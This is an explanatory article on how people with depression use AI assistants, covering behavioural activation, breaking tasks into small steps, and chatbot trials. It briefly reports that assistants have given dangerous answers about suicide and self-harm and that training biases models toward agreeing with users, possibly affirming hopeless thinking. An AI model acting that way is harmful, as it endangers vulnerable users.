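# AI assistants and depression: help with everyday tasks and harmful advice on self-harm

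## Depression, everyday tasks and AI assistants

Depression is a common mood disorder that affects how a person feels, thinks and handles daily activities such as sleeping, eating and working. The World Health Organization estimates that 332 million people had it in 2021. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that reply to requests in ordinary language. People with depression use them to talk about how they feel and to help with everyday tasks, such as writing a letter to a landlord or planning a morning. These assistants have also given some users dangerous answers about suicide and self-harm. Anyone in danger now can call the local emergency number or find a crisis line for their country through the online directory Find A Helpline.

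### Why small tasks become hard

Clinical depression lasts at least two weeks and often much longer. *Depression*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes the symptoms as potentially severe. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025) uses data from a US government health survey. It counts as depressed anyone who scored at least 10 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on how often each of nine symptoms has troubled a person in the past two weeks. A high score is a screening result, not a diagnosis. By that measure, 13.1% of Americans aged 12 and over had depression between August 2021 and August 2023, up from 8.2% ten years earlier. Of those with depression, 87.9% had at least some difficulty with work, home or social life because of their symptoms, and about 31% found these very or extremely difficult. Only 39.3% had seen a mental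 health professional for counselling or therapy in the past year. Depression was also three times as common among people below the poverty line as among those with incomes at least four times the poverty line, so it often affects people who can least afford to miss a bill.

To pay a gas bill, a person has to open the envelope, notice the due date, find the login, check that the account holds enough money and then pay before something else gets in the way. These steps rely on executive function, the psychological term for the mental abilities used to plan, start, switch between and finish tasks. Depression often weakens these abilities. Poor concentration can mean reading the same paragraph of a letter three times. Low energy makes every step harder, so a shower can feel like several separate tasks, from getting up and undressing to washing, drying off and finding clean clothes. Loss of interest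 takes away most of the small satisfaction that normally comes from getting something done.

Undone tasks then make matters worse, as when an unpaid bill leads to a late fee or an unanswered letter to a sterner one. A person who already feels worthless or guilty, as many people with depression do, may see the undone tasks as proof of laziness. Their mood drops and the next task seems harder. Behavioural activation is a treatment based on this link between activity and mood, in which the person plans and carries out small worthwhile activities instead of waiting for their mood to improve. An AI assistant can offer a more modest kind of help called task scaffolding, which lets a person do a task they could not start or finish alone by splitting it into steps, ordering them and prompting each one.

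### Suicidal ideation and self-harm

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from passing wishes to a definite plan. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) is a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies. It describes the range that clinicians work with, which starts with passive ideation (a wish to be dead without any intention of acting on it) and runs through active ideation, planning, intent and preparation to an attempt. Someone can move toward a crisis and back again, sometimes within a single conversation, so some clinicians doubt the value of assigning anyone a fixed level of risk.

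Self-harm is deliberately injuring oneself, with or without the intention to die. When there is no such intention, clinicians call it non-suicidal self-injury, and people often do it to relieve acute emotional pain. Saltz and Leibowicz treat non-suicidal self-injury as distinct from suicidal behaviour, but the two often occur in the same person over time. Past self-injury is among the strongest predictors of a later suicide attempt.

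Help with everyday tasks and harmful advice on self-harm both matter for any product that depressed people use. Suicidal thoughts are common enough in depression that clinicians count them among its diagnostic symptoms, and the last question of the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. Outside the clinic, *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026) surveyed an online panel of US adults under 50, and 18.2% said they had thought about killing themselves at least sometimes in the past year. The great majority of people with depression do not die by suicide, but a company whose assistant has many depressed users should expect many of them to have had suicidal thoughts, whether or not they mention it.

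### What an AI assistant is

Each of these assistants runs on a large language model. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of model as an enormous statistical machine for predicting language. The model calculates which words are likely to come next in a text, adds a few characters, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

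The model's behavior comes from training. The developer first trains it to predict the next word across a vast body of text, some of it harmful. This produces a program that can continue almost any kind of writing. The developer then trains it further on examples of good replies and on ratings of its own replies, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Much of an assistant's helpfulness, and much of its caution about dangerous subjects, comes from this second stage. The stage is also known to bias models toward agreeing with users, because people tend to give such replies high ratings. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a model with this bias may affirm a user's hopeless or dangerous thinking. Training also changes probabilities rather than installing fixed rules, so the same question can get a good answer one day and a poor one another.

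A company usually gives the trained model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message. It might set the tone, list subjects to avoid and specify which crisis line to recommend. Users do not normally see it. The model processes these instructions as text, along with everything the user writes, so they influence its replies but do not guarantee what it will say. Companies therefore add other software, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that sort messages by whether they show a risk of self-harm.

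An assistant's reply depends on the text available to it, which includes the system prompt, the conversation so far and, in some products, notes from earlier conversations or other files. Unlike a clinician, it usually can't see the person's face or look up a history of past suicide attempts.

General-purpose assistants are chatbots made for any kind of request. Purpose-built chatbots are designed and offered for mental health support, such as therapy exercises or symptom tracking. Early ones, like Woebot and Wysa, mostly followed decision trees, which made them predictable but unable to draft a letter to the council. Newer ones, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot, also generate their replies with language models, so the technical gap has narrowed and the two kinds now differ mainly in purpose and evidence. Developers have tested several purpose-built chatbots in clinical trials, with mixed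 results, while Bernaerts and colleagues point out that nobody has adequately validated general-purpose assistants for mental health support.

### How many people with depression use them

Estimates range from about a fifth to more than half, and much of the variation comes from whom the researchers asked and what they counted as use.

The survey closest to the question is a German one, *Large Language Models (LLMs) as mental health coaches* (Czaplicki, Rentzmann and colleagues, 2026). It covered 2,500 people aged 16 to 39 in March 2026, of whom 537 said that a professional had at some time diagnosed them with depression. Of those 537, 56% had recently used a language model for their mental health, and 185 (about a third) had used one specifically about their depression in the past 30 days. In the whole age group, 65% had at some point discussed their mental health with a chatbot as they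 would with a friend or therapist, according to *One in three younger people with depression uses AI for mental health*, a summary from the European Alliance Against Depression (EAAD).

The users with depression mostly liked the experience, and 75.3% felt empowered afterwards. Yet 52.9% reported thoughts of self-harm or suicide following the conversations. It is hard to tell whether the conversations caused these thoughts, because they are a symptom of depression and the survey had no comparison group of depressed people who had not used a chatbot. The German depression foundation, Stiftung Deutsche Depressionshilfe, reports that 62% of the users with depression thought AI had made a visit to a doctor or psychotherapist unnecessary. The foundation's chairman, Ulrich Hegerl, co-authored the survey, and the foundation offers its own online self-help programme.

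In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked first-time visitors to a university psychotherapy clinic in Essen, between October 2025 and March 2026, whether they had ever consulted an AI chatbot about mental health. Of the 812 who answered, 30.1% had, and the share was the same among the 604 patients with depression. Age probably explains much of why this figure is lower than the survey's 56%, since 42% of the clinic's patients under 40 had consulted a chatbot, compared with about one in ten of those aged 60 or over.

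In October 2025, 35% of the 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in Ueda's panel said they used AI for mental health at least once in a typical week. The odds were 1.71 times as high for people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety, after adjustment for income, age and other characteristics. People with suicidal thoughts were no more likely than others to use AI at all, but they had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, which Ueda defined as near-daily or hours-long use. Only 99 people met that definition, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The panel also does not represent the country. *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health*, which also surveyed US adults, found a lower overall share, 24%, and likewise found poorer mental health among users.

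Sentio University's *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support* reports that 48.7% of respondents used language models for support. This widely quoted figure needs careful interpretation because the respondents all had mental health difficulties and already used AI. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year before. Most of them had told no one about it.

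Nearly all of this use involves general-purpose assistants. Of 241 chatbot users in Essen, 150 named ChatGPT and 26 named Gemini; Diel and colleagues describe the use of purpose-built chatbots there as extremely sparse. Becker's Behavioral Health's *3 in 10 adults turn to digital mental health tools* reports that, among Americans who used digital tools, 60% had a mental health app and nearly 50% a general chatbot. Many mental health apps offer no conversation, so the higher figure for apps does not necessarily mean that purpose-built chatbots were more widely used.

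### What they ask for

In the Belgian survey by Bernaerts and colleagues, 82% of 276 members of the public who used chatbots for their mental health discussed personal concerns with them, and 55% discussed situations in their social lives. The most common reason for using chatbots this way was their constant availability, cited by 70%. For 38%, the reason was that they used chatbots for everything, including their mental health.

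Patients at the Essen clinic also made practical requests. Of the 100 who described their chatbot use in their own words, five had organised their days with a chatbot, and one found it "very helpful for structuring my daily routine". Four had it write letters, documents or other texts, three wanted help with decisions and one prepared for an appointment. Diel and colleagues warn against treating these counts as rates. The counts also probably understate practical help, because the clinic's opening question was about consulting a chatbot on mental health, and a patient who used ChatGPT only for overdue paperwork could truthfully answer no. Most general use of chatbots is practical. Bernaerts and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2024 and 2025, in which practical guidance and writing each made up 28%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

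Seventeen of the 100 Essen patients wrote that they had turned to a chatbot in acute distress or with suicidal thoughts, and one had used a chatbot for company while planning an attempt. Of 153 chatbot users with depression who answered a separate question, 93 had used one in what they regarded as a personal crisis, and 67 of them found it unhelpful.

### The same help, put to a harmful use

An assistant is useful to a depressed person because it will take on whatever task the person brings. It can turn a vague intention into a list of steps and fill in missing details, at any hour and without reproach. Each of these qualities becomes dangerous when the task serves self-harm. The assistant then provides a plan to someone who lacks the energy to make one, and a model biased towards agreement may also encourage them.

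Dangerous requests also do not always mention suicide. Some of the Essen patients with eating disorders had used chatbots for weight-loss plans, a routine request for most people but a symptom of these patients' illness. Someone who is finally catching up on paperwork and someone who does not expect to be alive next month could use the same words to ask for help putting their affairs in order.

Refusing every request from a user who mentions depression would not solve this. It would be over-refusal, which means declining requests that are safe and useful to answer, and it would deny help to the people who find it hardest to write an ordinary letter. Saltz and Leibowicz add that an assistant that ends the conversation during a crisis may leave the user alone, which they count as a possible harm in itself.

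## Breaking an everyday task into steps a depressed person can start

An assistant that agrees to help with an ordinary task has to offer help that a person with very little energy can use. Therapists who practise behavioural activation face the same problem. Task scaffolding uses their methods to help the person start one task, but it is not a treatment for depression.

### Why avoided tasks stay avoided

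In 1974 the psychologist Peter Lewinsohn proposed that depression starts and persists when people get too little reward from what they do. His model, which the PRO*MDD Study Protocol summarises, centres on positive reinforcement, in which a good result makes someone more likely to repeat an action. A person who stops seeing friends or finishing jobs loses those good results, feels worse and does still less.

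Avoidance is also rewarding. *Lift Your Low Mood*, a University of Exeter self-help workbook on behavioural activation, describes the relief people feel when they drop an activity that seemed too much. That relief leads them to avoid the next activity as well, and as their mood falls further, doing nothing brings even greater relief. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement because avoidance removes something unpleasant, which makes people more likely to do it again.

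Behavioural activation interrupts the cycle by scheduling activities. *Behavioural activation clinical practice manual* (Richards, 2017) describes it as starting to act while mood is low, just when a person tends to withdraw. Motivation often improves only after someone has begun, so a person who waits to feel ready may never start.

The University of Exeter divides activities into routine ones such as cooking, necessary ones such as paying bills, and pleasurable ones such as seeing friends, and recommends a mix. People will probably ask an assistant for help mostly with necessary activities. A week spent only on overdue paperwork may prevent some penalties but brings little enjoyment, so an assistant that helps to plan several days should include something pleasant.

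### How well it works when people deliver it

The main trial, COBRA, compared behavioural activation with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), an established treatment that also addresses negative beliefs. Richards, Ekers and colleagues (2016), in *Cost and Outcome of Behavioural Activation versus Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression*, randomly assigned 440 adults with depression in Devon, Durham and Leeds to one of the two treatments. Accredited therapists gave the CBT. Junior mental health workers with no professional training in therapy gave the behavioural activation, after five days of instruction and with an hour of supervision every fortnight.

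Average scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire fell in both groups, from between 17 and 18 at the start to 8.4 after a year. Among people with results at that point, 66% in each group had recovered. The difference between the groups was 0.1 points, and its margin of error stayed within 1.9 points, the largest shortfall the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

COBRA had no untreated group, so it can't show how many people would have improved anyway. A third of those assigned to behavioural activation attended fewer than eight sessions, even though a worker was expecting them. The trial excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal or had attempted suicide in the previous two months, and its manual required workers to assess risk at every appointment. Staff without a therapist's training could deliver the treatment, but they had supervisors and a procedure to follow if a patient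 was in danger.

Cochrane's *Behavioural activation therapy for depression in adults* reviewed 53 trials with 5,495 participants and found no difference in effectiveness between behavioural activation and CBT. People given behavioural activation were 1.4 times as likely to respond to treatment as those given usual care, but this advantage disappeared when the reviewers handled missing results more cautiously. Most of the findings were short-term, and the reviewers had mostly low to moderate confidence in them.

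The evidence is weaker for helpers with no clinical background. *Effectiveness of lay workers delivering behavioural activation for people with depression* (Othman, Blekkenhorst and colleagues, 2026) pooled six trials, all with a high risk of bias, and found a small reduction in symptoms (0.28 of a standard deviation). An AI assistant has less training and supervision behind it than most of these lay workers. Chatbots have been tested with real patients in separate trials.

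### Finding the first step

In this procedure, the assistant first finds out what is blocking the task. It then helps the person choose one task, cut it to a first step that takes a few minutes, set a time and place, and plan for an obstacle. Afterwards it checks back, acknowledges what the person did, and gives less help as they recover. The trials tested behavioural activation as a whole, so they do not show how much any one of these steps contributes.

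Suppose that Daniel, who has depression, has left a letter from the tax office unopened for three weeks and asks an assistant to help him deal with it. A poor reply gives him fifteen numbered steps, from clearing a table and opening the letter, through finding old payslips and drafting a response, to setting up a filing system so that it doesn't happen again. Each step is sensible, but Daniel has to read the list, hold it in mind and decide where to begin, and depression has weakened the abilities he needs for that. Most of the steps also depend on the contents of the letter, which he hasn't opened yet.

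A better reply starts by asking Daniel what happens when he goes to open the letter. Richards teaches therapists to trace avoidance from its trigger, through the feeling that follows, to what the person does to escape that feeling. Daniel's trigger is the envelope. He feels dread because he is sure it contains a fine he can't pay, and he escapes by putting it under a pile of magazines. Someone else might leave the same letter because they can't concentrate on official language, and would need a plain summary more than reassurance. A third person might have lost a password.

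One or two questions are enough, since a long interview becomes another task. The answers may reveal a problem that planning won't solve. If Daniel is in debt, he may need a debt adviser as well as help opening his post.

He may also mention the washing-up, the car and a friend he hasn't answered. The University of Exeter has people sort their activities by difficulty, then start with the easiest or with one that is necessary and urgent. Starting with an easy task gives people an early sense of accomplishment, which lifts their mood and makes them more likely to persist. *Can Simple Psychological Interventions Increase Preventive Health Investment?* describes a planning course that taught this principle to people who were struggling to do things they considered important.

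Daniel's letter is frightening and may be urgent, so he can't put it off until he has worked up to it. The University of Exeter advises splitting such a task into easier parts and, if it can't be made any easier, asking family, friends or a community organisation for help. In another University of Exeter booklet, a woman called Jane has to pay a gas bill and renew her car tax, and worries that some of her activities will be too hard. The person supporting her helps her grade them by difficulty before she tries any.

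Daniel's first step is to open the envelope, find the reply deadline, and stop. This should take about two minutes, has a clear end, and gives him the one fact he needs to choose the next step. He must be free to stop there, because if the assistant responds with fourteen more jobs, he will have good reason not to trust its next small request. The assistant can offer to show him the whole plan if not knowing what is coming would worry him more.

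Two minutes is a rule of thumb. The workbook grades activities by how hard they feel and sets no time limit. A two-minute phone call can be much harder than half an hour of washing up. If Daniel says the step still feels too big, the assistant should make it smaller without arguing about how little time it takes.

Some of the evidence for using AI in this way comes from people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which can also make it hard to organise and begin tasks. Hunter (2024), in *People with ADHD are turning to AI apps to help with tasks*, reported on people who used chatbots to turn goals into steps, and on Goblin.tools, a program that splits a task into a to-do list and can then split each item again. These are individual accounts from people whose difficulty may have different causes from those in depression, and one academic whom Hunter interviewed called the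 research on AI and ADHD "inconclusive". A person with ADHD may also enjoy the novelty of a new tool, as one counsellor observed of her clients, but a person with depression may enjoy very little.

### Fixing a time and planning for an obstacle

If a step has no set time, Daniel has to decide again later, when he may feel worse. The University of Exeter therefore has people write down what they will do, where, with whom, and in which part of the day. Daniel chooses to do his step at the kitchen table on Tuesday, straight after his morning coffee. Coffee is a better cue than ten o'clock because he has it even when he gets up late. If the assistant can't send a reminder, it should say so and suggest a phone alarm.

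In interviews for *Older Adults' Experiences of Telephone-Delivered Behavioral Activation with Mental Imagery*, some patients said the planning itself had made them more active. One woman in her sixties went from saying that they might do something to saying "tomorrow we will do it". Others found it motivating to see the plan in writing, and an AI assistant can easily write one out. These are the patients' own explanations, which the interviews could not test.

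The next step is to anticipate what could go wrong. *A Narrative Review of Empirical Literature of Behavioral Activation Treatment for Depression* describes an early form of behavioural activation in which patients imagined doing an activity to find out what might get in the way. An assistant can ask Daniel to imagine picking up the envelope on Tuesday. He expects to feel sick and put it down again.

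Richards recommends an "if-then" plan for such moments, which ties a particular trigger to a particular response. Psychologists also call this an implementation intention. The person decides beforehand what to do, so they do not have to work it out while distressed. Daniel plans to ring his sister if he feels sick when he picks up the envelope, and to open it while they talk. One plan is enough for a two-minute step, because a list of everything that might go wrong would bring back the problem of the fifteen steps.

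The treatment in COBRA combined if-then plans with activity records, scheduling and regular sessions with a mental health worker. The trial's results therefore support the treatment as a whole and can't show how much the plans added. The plans are easy to try, but an assistant should not present them as a proven remedy for depression.

Before moving on from the plan, the assistant should ask whether Daniel could do it on a bad day, because agreeing to ring a sister is much easier than ringing her when he feels ashamed.

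### When the person reports failure

On Tuesday afternoon, Daniel writes that he didn't do the task and that he is useless. If the assistant tells him not to worry and repeats the plan, it ignores what he just said. Giving him a new list of productivity tips is worse, because it implies that he failed because he lacked advice.

The assistant should ask how far he got. He says he had his coffee, picked up the envelope, felt sick and put it back. He did not ring his sister because he was embarrassed about the three weeks. The time and place worked, but the step was slightly too large, and the plan for the obstacle relied on ringing his sister, which he found harder than the letter. *Efficacy, moderators and mediators of cognitive behavioural analysis system of psychotherapy*, the protocol for a trial with hospital patients whose depression has resisted treatment, describes much the same approach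 to failed activities, in which clinicians analyse what went wrong and schedule the activity again.

The University of Exeter suggests making a failed activity easier, doing it in a different way, or finding someone who can help. Daniel could make the task easier by cutting the envelope open during the conversation and leaving the letter inside, then read the letter after dinner. Or he could photograph the letter without reading it and have the assistant tell him only the deadline and what the tax office wants. If his sister is too difficult to face, a neighbour or an adviser might help. The assistant should offer one of these options, probably the smallest, and keep the others for later.

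The assistant can't honestly promise that the letter is harmless, but it can say that opening the envelope won't change what is inside and will let him see how long he has to respond. If a second or third version of the step fails and a deadline may be close, the assistant should stop making it smaller and help him ask a person for help. It should also take seriously what he said about being useless, which may mean more than frustration with a letter.

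### Giving credit and reducing the help

That evening Daniel opens the letter and finds that he has four weeks to return a form. The assistant should give him specific, proportionate credit by saying that he opened a letter he had avoided for three weeks and now knows the deadline. Extravagant praise for opening an envelope can sound condescending to an adult who used to do it without thinking.

The theory behind behavioural activation also supports giving Daniel credit for the step. For three weeks he got relief from hiding the letter, and now he may get some from dealing with it. The assistant can help him notice this by asking him to rate his mood from 0 to 10 before and after the step. If his mood has not changed, or has dropped because the form looks complicated, the assistant should accept the answer. One completed task often won't lift depression, and a person who expects it to may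 conclude that they have failed again. Behavioural activation also teaches people to plan small rewards for themselves, such as an episode of a favourite programme after the paperwork.

As people recover, they need to take over the planning. Richards devotes the last phase of treatment to planning without clinical help and recognising the signs of relapse. The assistant might propose the first step for Daniel's form, then ask him what he thinks the first step is for the next letter. Later, it could ask only when he intends to do it. The amount of help should depend on how he is coping, because depression often returns and he may need the earlier level of help again in a bad month. Speaking to Hunter about ADHD, John Mitchell, a Duke University academic, compared AI to a life preserver that keeps people afloat although "you still don't know how to swim". Loss of independence is a risk in depression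 too.

### Advising on a task and doing it for the person

Some assistants can now act as agents, operating websites, email and calendars on a user's behalf. An agent could fill in and submit Daniel's form. This is very different from advice, which leaves him to start the task himself, the part he finds hardest.

Doing the task for him removes the difficulty completely and may save him from a penalty, but it gives him no practice at starting and probably less sense of achievement. It could also strengthen his avoidance if handing over each unpleasant letter brings the same relief as hiding it. In the trials of behavioural activation, people carried out the activities themselves, so those trials provide little evidence about tasks that software completes.

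How much the agent does can depend on how much harm a delay would do. Behavioural activation already allows other people to help with urgent tasks that a person can't manage, and a final demand due tomorrow is a good reason for an agent to do most of the work. If a letter isn't due for four weeks, the agent might fill in Daniel's name and address, mark the two questions that only he can answer, and leave him to check the form and submit it. Starting from a half-finished form is much easier than starting from a blank one, and Daniel still completes the task himself.

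A software agent can't open Daniel's paper letter, so a person still has to do that. An agent also needs access to accounts that may contain intimate information. Bram de Buyser, who created Goblin.tools, warned Hunter that connecting an assistant to email and a calendar means giving a large company access to personal correspondence. A depressed user may agree to this just to be rid of a task, so the agent should ask only for the access the job requires and get confirmation before it sends anything or spends money.

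### How well a chatbot followed the method

*Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a chatbot could deliver a behavioural activation session. The researchers built the chatbot from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for people aged 14 to 29 with depression. A long system prompt in German described each phase of the session, gave examples of good and bad conversations, and limited messages to 30 words. Early versions with more conversational freedom had strayed from the method, so the researchers made the chatbot follow the phases in a fixed order.

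*Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the study, describes seven phases. The chatbot greeted the user and asked about their mood, then explained how activity and feelings affect each other. It helped the user find enjoyable or meaningful activities, plan them, and deal with likely obstacles. It then explained positive reinforcement and helped the user choose rewards. Finally, it reviewed the plan and encouraged the user to track activities and mood.

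The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate 48 users, and no patients took part. They based the simulated users on clinical case descriptions and varied traits such as severity of depression, openness to suggestions and attitude to chatbots. Ten clinicians (two licensed psychotherapists and eight advanced trainees) read the conversations and rated the quality of behavioural activation on a 14-item scale. Each item ran from 0 to 6, with 3 counting as satisfactory for a human therapist.

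The mean score was 4.03, and 13 of the 14 items averaged above 3. The chatbot scored highest on assessing mood (5.42) and planning activities (4.98). It scored lowest on explaining positive reinforcement (2.92) and encouraging users to observe how activity affected their mood (3.02), so it could produce a tidy plan but often failed to convey why the plan might help.

It was also poor at judging whether a plan was suitable or feasible. In one session it accepted an evening nap as an activity without checking whether a nap was a good idea for that person. With Daniel, the same mistake would be accepting a plan to call his sister without asking whether he would do it.

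The researchers counted all seven phases as completed in every session, but in two sessions the chatbot largely stopped following the method. One simulated user kept asking for general self-help information, and another repeatedly asked what would happen if a suggestion didn't help. The chatbot answered each question and never got back to the plan. Many depressed people would ask the second question, and a good answer would return to the step they can try.

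The scores are probably higher than they would be with patients, because the users were simulated. Clinicians rated the simulated users 2.75 out of 6 for authenticity and only 1.23 for difficulty, even though the researchers had made some of them sceptical or unreceptive. They readily came up with pleasant activities, whereas one clinician said that real patients usually begin with "I don't know any activities". The same model also wrote both sides of each conversation, which may have reduced misunderstandings. Simulated users could agree to a plan without having to carry it out. Each test was a single session, so the chatbot never had to respond to a plan that had failed or reduce its help over time.

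The safety rating, 5.90 out of 6, has a similar weakness because the chatbot never had to use its instructions for a crisis. Some of the severely depressed characters were written to have suicidal thoughts, but none disclosed them. The quality scores are approximate, since another therapist who re-rated 18 of the sessions agreed only moderately with the original ratings. The study did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist, and newer models may show better judgement than GPT-4o.

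Kuhlmeier and colleagues propose changes to the system prompt that other developers could try. They would replace the general instruction to explain reinforcement with three smaller ones: define it with an analogy, give examples, and check that the user has understood. Users would fill in a fixed template with each activity, when they did it, their mood before and after, and anything they noticed. Further rules would tell the chatbot to question unsuitable activities or rewards and to return to the plan after a digression. They have not yet tested whether these changes work.

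## Measuring whether the help works

No published trial appears to have measured whether an AI assistant helps people with depression complete everyday tasks. Researchers have mostly measured symptoms. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) lists what 14 chatbot studies recorded. Nearly all used questionnaires on depression and anxiety, and some also recorded how attached people felt to the chatbot or how often they opened it. None counted completed tasks, such as letters answered or bills paid. Anyone who wants to know whether an assistant would help Daniel return his tax form has to infer it from trials that measured other outcomes.

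### Symptoms, functioning and finished tasks

Most of these trials used the PHQ-9. Some used the Beck Depression Inventory II (BDI-II), which has 21 questions and a maximum score of 63, compared with 27 for the PHQ-9, so a ten-point fall is a smaller change on the BDI-II than on the PHQ-9. A fall can also be real but too small to notice. Researchers often take about 3.3 points as the smallest change on the PHQ-9 that matters to patients.

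Other questionnaires measure daily functioning. The Work and Social Adjustment Scale has five questions, each scored from 0 to 8, on how much a person's problems interfere with work, running a home, social life and close relationships. The Overall Depression Severity and Impairment Scale (ODSIS) combines how severe the depression is with how much it interferes with daily life.

Task completion is simpler to define. The person names a task, such as returning a form by the 30th, and somebody later checks whether it was done.

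These measures can change independently. None of the scored PHQ-9 items is about paperwork, so Daniel could sleep better, eat better and score five points lower while the letter stays under the magazines. He could also return the form because his sister sat beside him, and feel just as low that fortnight. If a software agent submits the form for him, he may feel no better either. Functioning scales measure everyday tasks more directly, but they rely on a person's own judgement, and someone who feels less guilty may rate the same pile of post as a smaller problem.

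*Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, Sekizawa and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who work through online therapy programmes alone often recover only part of their daily functioning. Even studies of behavioural activation rarely measure directly how much more people do, according to *Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). Fisher and colleagues tried to measure this in adolescents with smartphone sensors and ratings by a language model. The sensors can probably detect that someone left the house, but not that they posted a letter.

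### Trials against a waiting list, no help or usual care

The best-known trial tested Dartmouth College's Therabot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. The Therabot group got a daily prompt for four weeks and could continue without prompts for another four. In that group, 95% used it, for about six hours on average. Im and Woo report a 51% fall in depressive symptoms and an advantage over the waiting list of about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for a psychological treatment.

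Staff monitored Therabot's conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. People who use a general-purpose assistant at home usually have no such monitoring. The Dartmouth researchers also warned that companion chatbots already on the market have not been trained or tested to treat clinical symptoms, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). They see a use for chatbots because therapists are scarce. The United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

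Most people with depression who use a chatbot use ChatGPT or something like it, and one small trial included ChatGPT. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, studied 147 English-speaking adults for three weeks. They asked 44 to complete nine sessions with ChatMind, an app whose chatbot identifies a problem and then looks for a solution or a small next step. They asked another 60 to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43 got no help.

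PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind than with no help, and by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT. Both differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences so large, but both were below the 3.3 points that matter to patients. Scores on the ODSIS, which covers interference with daily life, did not improve significantly in either group. This result is discouraging, and it is the most relevant in the trial because ChatMind looks for a small next step, which is close to task scaffolding. But the trial had so few people that the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement.

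The trial found no significant difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT, but the margin of error on the PHQ-9 was wide enough that either could be better by more than two points. Drop-out adds to the uncertainty, as only 39% of the ChatMind group and 62% of the ChatGPT group finished all their sessions. According to the paper's text, 60% to 65% of each group answered the final questionnaire, which is inconsistent with the 52% overall drop-out in its table of participants. The trial also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment and included some participants from a wellbeing app owned by ChatMind's parent company.

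Moodivate, an app based on behavioural activation, uses no language model. Its users set goals in different areas of life and attach measurable activities to them, such as dinner with a friend once a week. Jennifer Dahne of the Medical University of South Carolina and her colleagues tested it with 649 adults who had at least moderate depression. They gave 437 the app and left 212 with the usual care from their doctors, Psychiatric News reports. The main result is again a symptom score, even though much of the app's purpose is to get people to do specific things.

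Participants in a trial of a behavioural activation app started with BDI-II depression scores of around 33. After 12 weeks, scores had fallen by 10.3 points with the standard app, 9.9 with a version that let doctors follow their patients' progress, and 5.9 under usual care. App users were also more than twice as likely to reach remission. This is the strongest evidence that such software can relieve depression without a therapist. The ten-point fall alone would overstate the app's effect, because people without the app improved by more than half as much. Only a third of the app's users were still active in week 12. The version with doctor access did no better than the standard app, perhaps because only 14% of the doctors who could see their patients' progress ever looked.

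### Trials against other software or a workbook

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list shows whether it is better than nothing. A builder also needs to know whether it is better than a cheaper kind of help, and Limbic, a British company, tested its chatbot app against one. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores to the app or a digital workbook. Both covered the same CBT material for six weeks, but the app delivered it in conversation.

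People used the app much more than the workbook, opening it 9.6 times on average and spending 61 minutes on it, compared with 3.9 times and 16 minutes for the workbook. The workbook figures are slightly too low, because a tenth of that group printed it out at some point. Yet PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points with the app and 2.68 with the workbook. Scores on the Work and Social Adjustment Scale also improved at about the same rate in both groups, and an additional analysis provided moderate evidence that the app made no difference to them. Drop-out can't easily explain the similar results, since 83% of each group completed the last survey.

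McFadyen and colleagues did find one hint in the app's favour. Users who did its "guided sessions", which explore a problem and then suggest an exercise, improved more in daily functioning than people who had made reasonable use of the workbook. But these users chose to do the sessions, and someone with enough energy to sit through one may already have been recovering. The researchers present the result as something to test.

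The trial's original plan also had an outcome called "therapy completion". The researchers replaced it with time spent because they couldn't track which workbook pages people had viewed, and so couldn't tell which exercises people had finished. Completing a therapy exercise is different from doing an everyday task such as paying a bill, but the original outcome could have shown whether people did what they set out to do.

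Woebot Health compared two versions of its own chatbot in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025). The company gave 81 adults a version in which a language model wrote some of the replies and 79 a version that followed fixed rules. Each person took part for two weeks in the autumn of 2023. The generative version ran on OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

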